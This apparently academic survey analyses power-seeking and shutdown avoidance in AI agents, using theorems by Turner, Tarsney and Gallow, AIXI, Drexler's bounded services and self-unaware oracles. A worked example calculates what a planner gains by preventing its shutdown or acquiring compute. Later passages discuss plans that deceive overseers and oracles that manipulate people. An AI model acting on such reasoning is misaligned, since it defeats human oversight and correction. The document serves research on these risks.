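Here V*(s) is the total reward the agent collects if it starts in state s and acts optimally, and γ, a number between 0 and 1, determines the weight given to later rewards. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for starting in s, because the agent gets it whatever it does. The average is over the possible reward functions, and the factor in front keeps the result finite. In the example, being off has a power of 1/2 and the state in which the agent has stayed on has a power of 3/4.

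The theorems hold even without the even spread of values. Any four different values can be assigned to the four end states in 24 ways, and 18 of them put the highest value on an ending that the agent reaches by staying on. Turner and colleagues prove a general version. If the options in one part of the environment include a copy of the options in another, apart from the names of the states, then for most reward functions it is at least as good to go to the part with more options. "Most" refers to this kind of reassignment of values. The agent also has to look far enough ahead. An agent that cared only about the next state would compare being off with being at the junction before the other three endings, and would be equally likely to prefer either.

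The agent in the example doesn't need a concept of itself. "Off" is a state like any other, except that every action leads back to it, and an agent could avoid it the way a chess player who is ahead avoids stalemate. To apply the theorem to a real machine, though, we have to assume that the machine's model correctly predicts which events lead to "off". For the parcel planner, an accurate model would include the fact that no van responds to the planner's instructions after noon unless the battery arrives first. The model could store this simply as a regularity about batteries and vans, without representing a server or the fact that the server runs the planner.

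Such a planner would protect its server in this case, but perhaps in no other. If the company moved the program to a new building, the planner would have to learn the regularities again, while a planner with a self-model could work out that the new building also needs electricity. So a planner doesn't need a self-model to avoid shutdown, but having one lets it recognise kinds of shutdown it has never encountered.

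*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with fewer assumptions about goals and environments. It treats an agent's options as the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent can bring about. Here, too, death is just a point after which no choices remain, so a dead agent has only one option. With some idealisation, a living agent has that option as well, because it could do nothing, and it also has others. Tarsney proves that an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the larger set of options than a smaller set contained in it.

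### If the agent has to pay for thinking

All of these results ignore the computation an agent needs to plan. Turner and colleagues study optimal policies without accounting for the computation needed to find them. Benson-Tilsen and Soares acknowledge that their agent is more or less omniscient and that their model can't show when a bounded agent would start to behave this way. They argue that an agent that could work out how to take the resources probably would, but the theorems don't establish whether an agent could work this out.

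Suppose the agent in the example with four endings must compute the value of each one, and that values are again spread evenly between 0 and 1. Before any computation, every ending is worth 1/2 on average. Learning one value exactly has an expected benefit of 1/8, as it did for the game program with one unknown move. If computing a value lowers the agent's payoff by more than 1/8, the agent shouldn't investigate any ending, and no later stage of computation would make it worthwhile. The three endings are then worth no more to the agent than one, so it has no reason to prefer staying on.

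Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* makes the same point about people: a longer menu takes more deliberation, so it isn't irrational to want a shorter one. Tarsney's treatment of information has a similar limit. It is closely related to a theorem published in 1966 by I. J. Good, who also proposed the rational chess program. Good showed that free information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximises it, but information that an agent has to compute isn't free.

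But scarce computation also gives an agent a new incentive to seek more computing power, which would be useless to an agent that already computes everything instantly. If computation used no resources, the agent in the example could expect 3/4 from staying on instead of 1/2, almost whatever its goal. Benson-Tilsen and Soares expect that some convergent goals may apply only to bounded agents, such as acquiring computing power and knowledge of logical truths that are hard to compute. The agent will pursue these goals only if its model connects some action in the world with the resources its own thinking uses, and none of the metareasoning models described so far includes such a connection.

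### From useful to pursued

Bostrom infers that, since certain things would help with many goals, many agents will probably pursue them. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that this inference doesn't hold in general. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but that is no reason to expect Thorstad to rob a bank, because people also value fairness and the welfare of others. The argument for catastrophe needs an even stronger premise, that many agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. Gallow similarly objects that being a billionaire would be useful to almost anyone, but most people don't try to become one because it would take too much time and they would probably fail.

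The first of Thorstad's two further objections to the theorems of Turner and colleagues is that the result depends on how one counts states. Suppose an engineer replaces "off" with ten connected states, called Dreamland, where the agent does something harmless, such as counting sheep, and can never leave. If there are three other endings and each of the 13 gets an independent random value, the best ending is in Dreamland with probability 10/13, or about 77 per cent. Accepting this number would imply that we can make AI agents safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we instead think a sensible agent would see little difference between one sheep-counting state and another, the ten states amount to one, and the probability of staying on returns to about 3/4. But that answer relies on a judgement about what the agent values, not on the number of states.

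The second objection is that counting the reshuffled goals that favour avoiding shutdown doesn't show how likely a trained system is to have one of them. Thorstad imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, robbing her, blackmailing her and murdering her. A decent person ranks helping first, but 18 of the 24 ways of reassigning the same four values would put one of the crimes first. Upbringing doesn't assign values at random, so this count doesn't mean that decent people are lucky not to be criminals.

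*On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends its theorems about power-seeking from optimal policies to learned ones. That answers the objection that no real system is optimal, but researchers would still have to find out which goals training tends to produce. Defenders of instrumental convergence can also reply that they never meant to predict how a particular system would behave. According to Arbital, a claim of convergence is about what most possible agents would do by default. It leaves open whether developers will deliberately build an exception, and whether they will succeed.

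Gallow assumes random goals for the sake of argument and still finds less convergence than Bostrom. When an agent with random desires faces one final choice between two acts, it is equally likely to prefer either, even if one of them would destroy it. Gallow does find a bias towards acts that leave less to chance, towards acts that allow more choices later, and towards keeping one's current desires. The bias towards more choices explains the 3/4 in the example above, but it isn't the same as a bias towards survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, after which it faces the same choice if it survives. With up to nine rounds there are ten plans, and nine of them begin with pulling the trigger, so an agent that is equally likely to adopt any plan will probably choose roulette first.

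Only one of Gallow's three biases, the one towards keeping desires, clearly requires the agent to represent itself. Suppose an agent can either keep its present desires and then choose between a and b, or accept new desires that will make it choose a. If the three possible results (keeping its desires and getting a, keeping them and getting b, changing them and getting a) have independent random values, the probability that keeping its desires allows the best result is 2/3. To work this out, the agent has to predict what it would choose after the change, which means representing its own desires as something that can vary and that causes its actions. An agent deciding whether to enhance its own intelligence faces a similar but harder prediction. Gallow suggests that such an enhancement may leave more to chance, since the agent can't foresee what its cleverer successor will decide, and that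 an agent with random desires might therefore be less inclined to choose it.

Tarsney defends a limited version of the thesis against these criticisms. Power is a convergent goal whenever one option includes everything that another offers, but many real options can't be ranked this way. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes, and one option lets the agent rule out any one of them, leaving the other nine equally likely. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with 1/12 for each of the rest. An agent that only wants to avoid one outcome prefers the first option, which gives it a utility of 1 instead of 11/12. An agent that wants just one outcome prefers the second, which gives it a utility of 1/4 instead of 1/9. So neither option gives more power in a sense that would predict which one an agent with unknown goals would choose.

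The thesis predicts more when near-absolute power is within reach, because an agent that can bring about nearly any outcome can satisfy nearly any goal. Tarsney thinks it may predict relatively little in a world of many competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out other good things. But Tarsney remarks that even a 50-50 chance that the first superintelligent agent would seek power is more than enough reason to worry.

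### Behaviour that training selects

An agent may also acquire resources without any model that connects them to its goals. Arbital mentions that when an internal property of a system affects some result, optimising for that result can implicitly optimise the property, even if the system has no model of the connection. Its article on instrumental convergence describes how this could lead a system to seek computing power. Programmers give the system more of it, the system starts to achieve its goals better, and training reinforces whatever the system was doing that brought this about.

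Suppose the parcel company trains a neural network to dispatch its vans and rewards it for early deliveries. The network can send messages to the depot's other systems, one of which happens to reserve extra processor time. Versions of the network that send this message on busy mornings find better routes and get higher rewards, so training makes the behaviour more common. The network may have no representation of processors or of itself. Similarly, the mail sorter of Russell and Subramanian used its time well because the optimising took place outside the program.

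An ideal paperclip maker would seek a piece of information only after calculating that it would lead to more paperclips. Humans have a separate drive, curiosity, because natural selection shaped their ancestors long before any of them could make such a calculation. Most people are curious about many things they will never use.

A single request for more resources could come from a habit or a plan, but changing the circumstances may help distinguish them. If the company changes the message that reserves processor time, the trained network will probably keep sending the old one, at least until further training. It may also reserve time when there is nothing to compute. A planner with a model of how processor time helps would look for the new message and stop reserving time it has no use for.

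### AIXI, a planner outside its world

Planning ability alone doesn't guarantee that an agent will develop a self-model, as shown by AIXI, an idealised agent that Marcus Hutter described in 2000. At each step, AIXI sends an action to its environment and receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could have produced its observations so far in response to its actions, and halves a program's weight for each additional bit of length. It then chooses the action with the highest expected total reward under this weighting.

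AIXI needs unlimited computation, so nobody can build it, but in theory it learns to do well in a very wide range of environments. Each candidate program it considers describes a world that responds to AIXI's actions but does not contain the process that chooses them. No candidate could describe that process exactly, because the candidates are all computable and AIXI is not.

In a standard thought experiment, an AIXI-like robot has an anvil and can reach its own computer. The robot may have learned that heavy objects crush boxes, but it cannot represent that what is inside this box does its thinking. It might drop the anvil on the computer out of curiosity about what it would see next. In some of its candidate programs, the observations go blank and the rewards stop after the anvil falls, much like the "off" state of Turner and colleagues. If those programs had enough weight, the robot would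 leave the computer alone. But it has never been off, so its own history contains no direct evidence for them.

Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model leaves out what researchers call embedded agency, the problem of describing an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. They wanted to extend the model to cover this and named a 2012 proposal by Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring as a possible starting point, but they weren't sure how to do it.

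AIXI's formalism also leaves out the time and other resources its computation takes. The environment doesn't change while AIXI considers programs, however many there are, so a faster computer would never help it choose. A planner that rations its computation at least represents these resources.

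## Whether a model of one's own computation is such a self-model

The parcel planner stops searching after 23 minutes because the time penalty for another minute would exceed the improvement from searching. It needs only a curve, a clock and a time penalty to work this out. From the same three things, it could calculate how much it would gain from a faster processor and how much it would lose by being stopped early. A planner that sought computing power or resisted interruption would have to act on figures like these, which the parcel planner can't do.

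### What a faster processor would be worth

On the present processor, a route has a quality of 100(1 − e^(−0.1t)) after t minutes of search. Each minute of delay costs one point, and the best net value is about 67.0. A processor twice as fast does two minutes' work in one, so the curve becomes

quality after t minutes = 100(1 − e^(−0.2t))

With the faster processor, the slope of the quality curve falls to one point per minute after 5 ln 20 minutes, or about 15.0. Quality is then 95 and the net value is about 80.0. The van leaves eight minutes earlier with a better route, so the faster processor is worth about 13 points per problem.

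Suppose a planner must give up 20 points for the extra speed. With one problem to solve, it would lose about 7 points overall. With two, it would gain 26 points from the speed and come out about 6 ahead. If the second problem is uncertain, the trade raises the expected score when that problem's probability is above about 53 per cent.

For a processor s times as fast as the present one, the best net value is 100 − (10/s)(1 + ln 10s). Each doubling adds less than the one before:

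| Processor speed | Best stopping time (minutes) | Net value | Gain from the last doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23.0 | 67.0 | – |
| 2 | 15.0 | 80.0 | 13.0 |
| 4 | 9.2 | 88.3 | 8.3 |
| 8 | 5.5 | 93.3 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 3.2 | 96.2 | 2.9 |

Quality can't exceed 100, so even an infinitely fast processor would add only 33 points per problem. If each doubling of speed subtracts 20 points from the planner's total, a planner with one problem should not double its speed, a planner with two should double it once, and a planner with ten should double it four times.

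The same calculation applies to an interruption. If somebody stops the planner at minute 10, the route has a quality of 63.2 and a net value of 53.2. Preventing the interruption would therefore be worth about 13.8 points, or 1.4 if it has only a 10 per cent chance of happening. Preventing one at minute 30 would be worth nothing, because the planner will have finished by then.

The loss is this small because an anytime algorithm always has a route to return. Suppose a contract algorithm needs 23 minutes to produce a route of the same quality and returns nothing if stopped earlier. Stopping it at minute 10 gives a net value of −10, so preventing the interruption would be worth about 77 points. A designer who wants a planner to have little reason to resist being stopped can therefore start by making sure it can return a usable plan whenever it is interrupted.

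Speed and protection from interruption are partial substitutes. If the planner will certainly be stopped at minute 10, the faster processor raises its net value by 23.3 points, from 53.2 to 76.5, so it is worth buying even for a single problem. Once the planner has the faster processor, preventing the interruption adds only 3.6 points.

### What the planner would have to add

A planner that can only continue or stop can't act on any of these figures until it has an action that changes its resources or when it is interrupted. The company could give it a button that orders the processor, or a command that postpones the shutdown. Sometimes an ordinary action is enough. *Pacing Outside the Box* (2024) reports that a neural network playing Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, walks in circles, which gives it more time to form a plan.

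The planner also needs a model that links this action to its own performance. If the model includes only that pressing the button loses 20 points, the planner will never press it. It would be enough to add one rule, that pressing the button replaces the first curve with the second. For the shutdown command, the rule would be that the action moves the interruption from minute 10 to some later minute.

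With these two additions, the planner will give up anything less than 13 points for a doubling, and up to 13.8 to avoid being stopped at minute 10, even if it never plans another route. To give up 20 points, it must also have a stake in something beyond the present problem. It has to care about tomorrow's route and expect that it, or some planner using the same processor, will plan that route. Hay and colleagues' decision process ends when the planner acts, so it can't include a second problem.

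The extra line does what a self-model is for, which is to let the planner predict how an action in the world will affect its own operation, but it covers only one button. The planner still doesn't represent a processor, and it couldn't infer that a leaking roof above the server room threatens the second curve. A designer can write such a line in a minute, whereas a general self-model would have to let the planner work out such lines itself, including ones nobody thought of.

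A self-model alone does not let a planner judge how much computing power is worth. The planner might represent its server, the power supply and the supplier's catalogue in great detail and still be unable to work out whether doubling its speed is worth 20 points, because it needs the curves in its computation model for that. The arguments for seeking computing power therefore require both metareasoning, to estimate what the extra power is worth, and a self-model, to work out how to get it. The argument for survival depends less on metareasoning, because a planner can often predict that it will achieve nothing after noon even if it doesn't know exactly how fast its search improves.

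### Better planning as the common subgoal

The worked case measures both extra speed and freedom from interruption by the quality of the resulting plans. The essay *P₂B*, which stands for "Plan to P₂B Better", generalises this by arguing that all the familiar convergent subgoals are instances of one maxim, to bring about more or better planning towards one's goal.

The essay goes through the subgoals that Omohundro and Bostrom listed. Self-preservation keeps an existing planner with the right goal running. Keeping one's goals intact has the same effect, since a planner whose goal has changed no longer counts as one with the right goal. Self-improvement makes a planner better at planning, and acquiring resources gives it better options. Recruiting followers or building a successor adds planners. A planner usually applies these subgoals to itself first, because it is nearly always one of the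 planners close at hand.

The reasoning behind the maxim is that a planner unable to reach its goal in one obvious step can pass the task to something closer to the goal, most often its own future self. For example, someone who glances up from a phone while walking through a building will know a moment later where the door handle is and plan the next movement better.

This example doesn't require a self-model. A planner in an ordinary Markov decision process can look for the handle because it predicts that looking will reveal where the handle is, and that the best action depends on where it is. Buying a processor also follows the maxim, but a planner can't choose it for that reason unless its model connects the purchase with its later planning. So the maxim covers subgoals that require quite different knowledge. The essay partly allows for this when it says that a planner that failed to recognise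 the importance of better planning, or was unable to pursue it, would not correct its own shortcomings. The parcel planner recognises the importance of searching for longer, but has no access to other kinds of better planning.

One commenter objects that an optimal policy could in principle be a table that lists an action for every state. Such a table can't improve its planning, yet the theorems on power-seeking apply to it. Another commenter replies that the essay defines planning so broadly that anything which acts like a planner is one, so the table plans better whenever it takes actions that help it later. This reply keeps the maxim true, but the maxim then implies nothing about what the table represents. The essay concedes that its claim is close to true by definition, and defends it as a useful way of thinking about agency. A third commenter points out that one could as easily describe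 better planning as a way of using more resources.

Another danger is that a planner that always improves its planning never acts. The essay's answer is that a planner should take an obvious action towards its goal whenever one is available. In the comments, one of its authors goes further, suggesting that the best approach to almost any goal is to concentrate on better planning and only occasionally put a little effort into the goal itself.

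Metareasoning gives a more definite answer, which depends on the numbers. With one problem, the parcel planner should search for 23 minutes, buy no doublings and send the van. With ten problems, it should spend 80 points on four doublings, which add about 292 points. "Mostly plan to plan better" is therefore good advice for a planner with a long future and improvements that take few points, but not for one with a single problem to solve. Tarsney suspects that the convergence of power has limited predictive value, and the same is true of this maxim, because it identifies things that would help without estimating how much a planner should give up for them.

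### Tasks with an end

K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for work on nanotechnology, thinks that most useful AI systems will have no long future to plan for. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) describes advanced AI as a large collection of services that each perform a task of limited scope and duration. For example, Google's translation system has no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given, and even a far more intelligent version would have no other goal.

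Drexler reaches this conclusion from Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which allows a superintelligent system to have a goal that ends this afternoon. Bostrom's argument for self-preservation doesn't cover such a goal. Drexler argues that when a task will soon be over, pursuing longer-term subgoals such as acquiring resources wastes effort and brings no net benefit. AI Impacts' *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* makes a similar exception for utility maximisers whose goals are easily satisfied or concern only the near future.

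The parcel planner with one problem and a processor priced at 20 is a clear example of what Drexler has in mind. Even with both the button and the line in its model, it would not press the button. But at a price of 10 it would press, and end up with 70 points instead of 67. The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah notes this exception. In a summary also titled *Reframing Superintelligence*, Shah (2019) writes that a service will have none of the standard subgoals unless they help with the task before it reaches its bound. Drexler's wording is compatible with the exception, since it concerns longer-term subgoals. A short task limits how much a planner will pay for resources, but whether it buys any depends on the price.

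Drexler also discusses an apparent counterexample. Around 1990, the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarked in conversation that the enormous subgoal of turning all accessible resources into chess-playing machinery could serve a goal as narrow as playing the best possible game of chess. According to Drexler, the instrumental convergence thesis generalises this remark.

Minsky's chess player has a narrow goal but no penalty for using time or machinery. Every further doubling in the table adds something, so without a penalty the planner would never stop. With a penalty of 20 points per doubling, a planner with only one game to play stops before the first. Drexler's requirement that services finish their tasks without undue cost or delay serves the same purpose as the cost term in metareasoning. A planner that weighs its computation against a cost is in this respect closer to Drexler's services than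 to Minsky's chess player.

But rational metareasoning guarantees only that a planner weighs the costs its designer specified, so the cost term has to include every resource the planner uses. Suppose the parcel planner's utility counts only minutes of delay, and it can borrow the payroll department's processors overnight. Using them doesn't lower its utility, so it will take as many as it can get to plan a single route, even though the employees then won't be paid on time.

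Drexler's second argument is about how such systems are developed. Developers optimise services for their tasks, and computation spent on anything else makes a service slower or more expensive. Strong optimisation should therefore suppress off-task actions, modelling and planning. Suppose engineers train a route planner on one problem at a time and subtract the price of any processor from its score. At a price of 20, versions that press the button score 60 and versions that don't score 67, so training removes the habit. It may also remove the line in the model that links the button to the second curve, since a planner that never presses the button doesn't need it. At a price of 10, the same training would strengthen both the habit and the link. Optimisation suppresses activities that don't improve the score, but some activities the engineers wouldn't want can improve it.

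Commenters on Shah's summary disagree about how far this protection extends. One expects that AlphaZero, a program that learned Go by playing against itself, could get far better than any human without ever deciding to break out into the physical world for more computing power. That commenter is unsure how much less bounded a task can become before this changes. Shah adds that a system with no experience of breaking out would be bad at it, and its first attempts would score poorly, so training would discourage more of them. Donald Hobson replies that an algorithm that gets stuck so easily wouldn't be very intelligent, because intelligent systems can carry out some complicated plans correctly the first time.

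Hobson's reply is a strong objection for systems that plan while they are in use. A planner with an accurate model doesn't have to press the button 20 times to learn whether doing so is worthwhile, because it can calculate the result beforehand, as in the worked example. Shah similarly says in the summary that the usual worry is about agents that keep learning or planning after training. For these agents, Drexler has to rely on the first argument, about bounded tasks.

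Drexler agrees that AI as a whole will tend to acquire resources and improve its technology. He calls these tendencies tropisms, and says they come from many local incentives and don't require an agent that plans for them. At the parcel company, for example, the managers can compare 13 points per route with a price of 20 as easily as any planner could, and they will buy a faster processor for a planner that saves enough driving.

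In *The Resource Frame* (2026), Drexler accepts that arguments for instrumental convergence are correct given their conditions, and stresses the condition that a system acts on final goals rather than merely reasoning about them. The essay argues that developers select AI systems for their usefulness to people, so a drive to survive doesn't become their organising principle by default, as it did for animals. It allows that language models can pick up goal-directed and even self-preserving behaviour from human writing. A planner that had picked up such behaviour could reach for the shutdown command without calculating anything, so the 13.8 points would play no part.

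### Planning for somebody else

Some services make plans for the world and have a broader view of it than a translator does. Drexler's example is a proposed system for engineering design. One component talks with the client, another turns the client's wishes into technical specifications, and a third generates, simulates and scores candidate designs. People and other AI systems screen the results before anybody builds anything. Drexler points out that no component has the task of improving its own structure or maximising a utility function over states of the world.

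The planning component in the worked case has no action that affects its own processor, but it may still include such an action in a plan. Suppose the parcel company asks a planning service for the best way to organise 30 mornings of deliveries. A plan that begins by doubling the speed of the route planner gains about 391 points for a price of 20, so a good service should recommend it. If the service runs on the same processor as the route planner, it has recommended an upgrade for itself without needing to represent that fact.

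Nobody would object to this recommendation, but Wei Dai, commenting on Shah's summary, asks about worse ones. If somebody asks a plan-making service for a plan to cure cancer, why would being bounded stop the service from producing a plan that causes human extinction and includes deceiving anyone who might prevent it? Shah answers that the dangerous subgoals are now "one level up", in the plan instead of in the service. Shah feels this is a different and easier problem, partly because people can read a plan before they carry it out, but can't say exactly why it should be easier. Wei Dai replies that someone in a hurry could connect the service to a program that has internet access and executes the plans without anyone reading them first.

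*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* distinguishes instrumental convergence from "success-conditioned convergence", the claim that most plans that achieve a hard goal, such as a major scientific advance, involve the AI behaving dangerously. Wei Dai's worry is closer to this claim. It requires that dangerous plans are common among those the planning service would consider and rank highly, and that somebody carries one out, but it doesn't require the service to have a self-model or any interest in its own future.

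Ngo (2019), in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, looks for the missing stakes in the system that coordinates individual services. The services themselves may well be short-sighted, but something has to combine them for new and complicated tasks. An overseer that did this on a large scale would need broad knowledge of the world and would have to carry out plans over long periods. If it pursued goals, it could use the services to achieve them. Ngo guesses that Drexler would build the overseer from bounded services too, in which case they disagree about whether such an overseer could compete with a unified system. Ngo also expects companies to remove people from these arrangements once human involvement no longer improves the decisions, and eventually to give the whole system a goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agrees that this would be dangerous.

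An overseer of this sort gets most of the additions as part of its job. Allocating processors is one of its actions, and it can't do this well without a model of how processors affect planning. It also plans over a longer horizon. With 250 mornings ahead and doublings still at 20 points each, it should buy ten, which makes the processor about a thousand times as fast. If its own planning runs on the same machines, its model may still omit that fact. But the mathematics of allocating processors to itself is the same as for any other service, so leaving itself out would take deliberate engineering.

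Critics also doubt that a short-sighted system could do long tasks. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* argues that skill at long tasks, such as large and novel engineering projects, comes with behaviour that looks like wanting things. A system that builds a bridge over several years must return to the work after each setback. Such a system can hardly avoid having stakes beyond its present step, but this doesn't show that its stakes extend beyond the bridge.

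### An oracle with no concept of itself

A designer could instead leave the system's stakes unchanged and remove the link between its actions and its own operation. *The Self-Unaware AI Oracle* (Byrnes, 2019) proposes a system that learns to predict data about the world, such as everything on the internet, and builds a model in which nothing has the special status of "me". People would ask it for predictions. For example, they could have it search its model for the least improbable scenario in which somebody finds a cure for cancer within ten years, and then try the treatment themselves.

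Such a system could read in the news that a project in Mexico runs an oracle on a certain supercomputer. It could study the oracle's source code and predict roughly what the oracle will do, but it would never conclude that it is itself the oracle. Byrnes therefore expects it to have no tendency to deceive people or preserve itself. He presents the proposal as preliminary brainstorming.

In the discussion below the post, Byrnes says that a system needs two kinds of knowledge to learn how its decisions affect the rest of the world. It must know what operations it is performing, for instance that it has just written a 0 into a certain register, or that it is thinking about turtles. It must also know what these operations cause, such as programmers reading the register and changing their behaviour. Byrnes wants to remove the first kind of knowledge.

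Another commenter would rather remove the second ingredient, by excluding from the system's data any information the system has influenced, but considers this very hard. The commenter had worked for a company that removed personal details from advertising data to the required legal standard, yet the company could still narrow each record down to about three people. Byrnes agrees that this is difficult and thinks the first ingredient is a more manageable software design problem.

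Shah agrees that an oracle without self-knowledge would probably be safe, but doubts that anyone knows how to build one. Knowing that you affect the world often helps you predict it, so a system that learns to predict well may learn this too. One of the designs Byrnes suggests imitates the human neocortex, and humans are self-aware. Shah doesn't see how to tell in advance whether a system would lack self-knowledge. Byrnes conceded that another example, an idealised predictor with unlimited computing power, was less clear than it had seemed.

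### Whether metareasoning supplies the missing knowledge

A metareasoning planner has a lot of knowledge of the first kind. After ten minutes, the parcel planner's records show how long it has searched, that its route has a quality of about 63, and that another minute will add about 3.5 points. These facts are about the planner's own operations, just as the fact that a system is thinking about turtles is about that system's operations.

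However, Byrnes's first ingredient is knowledge within the system's model of the world. The parcel planner keeps its street map at the object level and its curve at the metalevel, and nothing on the map refers to the curve. Byrnes recommends almost the same separation, with an automatic check to keep the world-model from mixing with information about how the system builds and uses it. So metareasoning doesn't have to supply Byrnes's first ingredient, and a planner with cleanly separated levels could ration its computation without being aware of itself.

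The separation is hard to maintain when the penalty for thinking longer depends on what is happening in the world. The parcel planner can use a constant penalty of one point per minute, but the intensive-care program needs the probability its object level is calculating to estimate how harmful a delay would be. Lin and colleagues' model removes the separation by combining the world and the planner's "state of mind" in a single decision process.

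Such planners also have a little of the second ingredient. The intensive-care program, for instance, represents that a minute of computing leaves the patient untreated for another minute, which is an effect of its own operation on the world. So a planner can have both of Byrnes's ingredients in a modest form and still have no reason to protect or enlarge its computer.

This is because both ingredients concern the path from the computation to the world. An agent that protects or improves itself also needs a path back, in which its action changes something in the world and that change affects its later computation. The line connecting the button to the second curve is a very short path of this kind, but the model of Lin and colleagues has no such path.

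The outward path may be enough for the danger that Byrnes mainly discusses, an oracle that manipulates people through its answers. If a route planner had learned that the dispatcher ignores long warnings, it could hide a risky detour in one without representing anything about its own server, but it would also have to choose its messages for their effects. As another commenter on Byrnes's post argues, a system that picks its text by predicted consequences is an agent whether or not its memory contains the sentence "I am running on this computer", and adding that sentence to a system that doesn't choose this way won't make it an agent.

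Removing self-knowledge also doesn't stop selection from favoring systems that preserve themselves. A commenter offers evolution as a counterexample, since it has no knowledge of itself but has produced ever more things that evolve. Byrnes replies by distinguishing systems that stumble on a useful action and then repeat it, like a population of bacteria, from systems that foresee its usefulness, like people. He considers only the second kind unusually dangerous, but concedes that a system can come to preserve itself without either ingredient. Another commenter describes how this could happen to oracles if people shut down some projects and keep others. Any bias in an oracle's predictions that makes people keep it running will become more common among the surviving oracles, even if none of them represented the possibility of being shut down.

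Shah's doubt is easy to resolve for the planners in the worked case, because anyone can read their variables and see whether a line connects the button with the curve. A neural network that learns when to stop computing has no such list of variables. If it was also trained on text, its training data included many descriptions of servers, power cuts and processor prices, and the designer can't tell from the training procedure whether the network connects any of them with its own operation.

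## Experiments with search programs that choose their computations

Anyone can read a hand-built search program's code to see which facts about its own computing it stores and what its actions can change. But researchers mostly built these programs to test whether choosing computations by their value leads to better decisions for the same effort. The theory doesn't settle this, because every working version relies on approximations and choosing computations also takes time.

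### Othello and Go

Russell's Othello program MGSS2 refines the one he built with Wefald. When the older program looked further into a position, it evaluated every position that could follow. MGSS2 evaluates them one at a time and stops when the rest aren't worth evaluating. To judge this, it uses statistics on how much the values of follow-up positions usually vary in Othello. After evaluating three of ten, for example, it can estimate how good the best of all ten is likely to be.

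Russell played MGSS2 against an alpha-beta search with the same evaluation function, the formula that scores a position without looking further ahead. Any difference in their results therefore came from which positions each program examined. The games began from random positions, and the programs took turns playing black.

| Depth of alpha-beta search | Wins for MGSS2 | Wins for alpha-beta | Positions examined by MGSS2 | Positions examined by alpha-beta |
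|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 8 | 9,280 | 44,866 |
| 6 | 6 | 2 | 76,371 | 4,640,323 |

At depth 6, MGSS2 examined about one sixtieth as many positions. The wins are weaker evidence than the position counts, because Russell adjusted the program's time penalty at each depth so that it would play at least as well as its opponent. There were also only eight games, and a program of equal strength would win six or more of them about 14 per cent of the time. Russell called the results preliminary.

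Russell measured search effort in positions rather than time, so his results leave out the time MGSS2 spends estimating what each step is worth before taking it. The estimate uses an integral that Russell admits is hard to evaluate during play, so the program relies on tables and approximations. MGSS2 would lose its advantage at depth 6 if this estimation made each position take 60 times as long, and at depth 2 if it made each position take five times as long.

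Hay and colleagues ran a much larger test in Go. They modified Pachi, a strong Go program, to choose among first moves by the value of information and to use UCT, the bandit method, deeper in the tree. The modified program played against Pachi's ordinary UCT engine. Nobody had a prior distribution for how good a Go move would be, so the modified program used an upper limit on how much its choice could improve with further simulations. When this limit fell below a threshold for every move, the program stopped simulating, played a move, and saved its unused simulations for later moves. The opponent could also save simulations, under its own stopping rule.

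On a 9 by 9 board, with 10,000 simulations per move, the modified program won 64 per cent of its games. Hay and colleagues repeated each experiment 1,000 times, so the standard error is about 1.5 percentage points. The benefit was smaller with fewer simulations, because stopping early then led to poor moves. It was also smaller with more, because later moves already had enough simulations and gained little from the simulations saved earlier.

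Hay and colleagues set the threshold of one in a million using calibration games of the same kind. They also left out Pachi's more advanced engines, whose extra features would have obscured the effect under study. The match is therefore evidence about UCT on small boards, but it doesn't show how much the strongest Go programs would have gained. In a simpler test, with 25 options and no tree, the bandit rule UCB1 did considerably worse than the value-based rules at every budget from 200 to 2,000 simulations.

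### Learning the value of a computation

Callaway and colleagues wanted a general method that wouldn't stop too early, as the one-step policy does. Before costs, the benefit of running a computation and then continuing as well as possible is at least the one-step benefit and at most the value of perfect information. Their method, Bayesian metalevel policy search, estimates the value by interpolating between these limits:

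estimated value = w₁ × one-step benefit + w₂ × value of perfect information + w₃ × value of perfect information about the relevant facts − w₄ × cost

The first three weights add up to 1. The third term helps in large problems, where perfect information about everything would be worth far more than any realistic series of computations. The fourth weight is at least 1, since a computation that is useful only when others follow it has to justify those computations too. The method finds the weights by trying one set on many simulated decisions, recording the average result, and using the results so far to pick the next set.

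In the earlier game example, a program that has simulated one win calculates that a second simulation has no one-step benefit, so it stops. But perfect information about the move would still be worth 1/24, or about 0.042. If the program averages the two figures, zero and 0.042, it estimates the benefit at 0.021. This is more than the penalty of 0.01, so it correctly continues.

Callaway and colleagues compared the method with several others on two main kinds of problem. In one, a program chose among two to five options with unknown success rates after running at most 24 simulations. In the other, it planned a path through a branching tree in which every place held a hidden gain or loss of 1, and it could reveal any of these in advance for a penalty. The scores are averaged over a range of penalties for computing, and the tree scores are per step of the path.

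| Method | Choosing among options | Planning in trees |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal policy | 0.660 | – |
| Blinkered policy | 0.656 | 0.368 |
| Bayesian metalevel policy search | 0.654 | 0.392 |
| One-step policy | 0.60 | 0.307 |
| Standard deep reinforcement learning | 0.58 | – |
| Always computing as much as possible | 0.20 | −1.740 |

Callaway and colleagues could calculate the optimal policy only for small trees, because larger ones would have taken more than six hours. On the small trees, their method reached 98.4 per cent of the optimal score. The deep reinforcement learning program did worse although it trained on more than five times as many decisions, probably because it had to learn from scratch what the formula already contains.

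A last test deducted the metalevel's own running time from the time available for simulations. In the tornado example, the emergency manager has 24 hours, one supercomputer and 10 or 30 cities to consider. Failing to evacuate a city that the tornado hits is 20 times as bad as evacuating a city. The program took one to three milliseconds to choose each simulation, which Callaway and colleagues counted as 3.6 seconds to be safe. This left time for at most one fewer simulation, and the evacuation decisions were still better than when the manager divided the simulations evenly among the cities.

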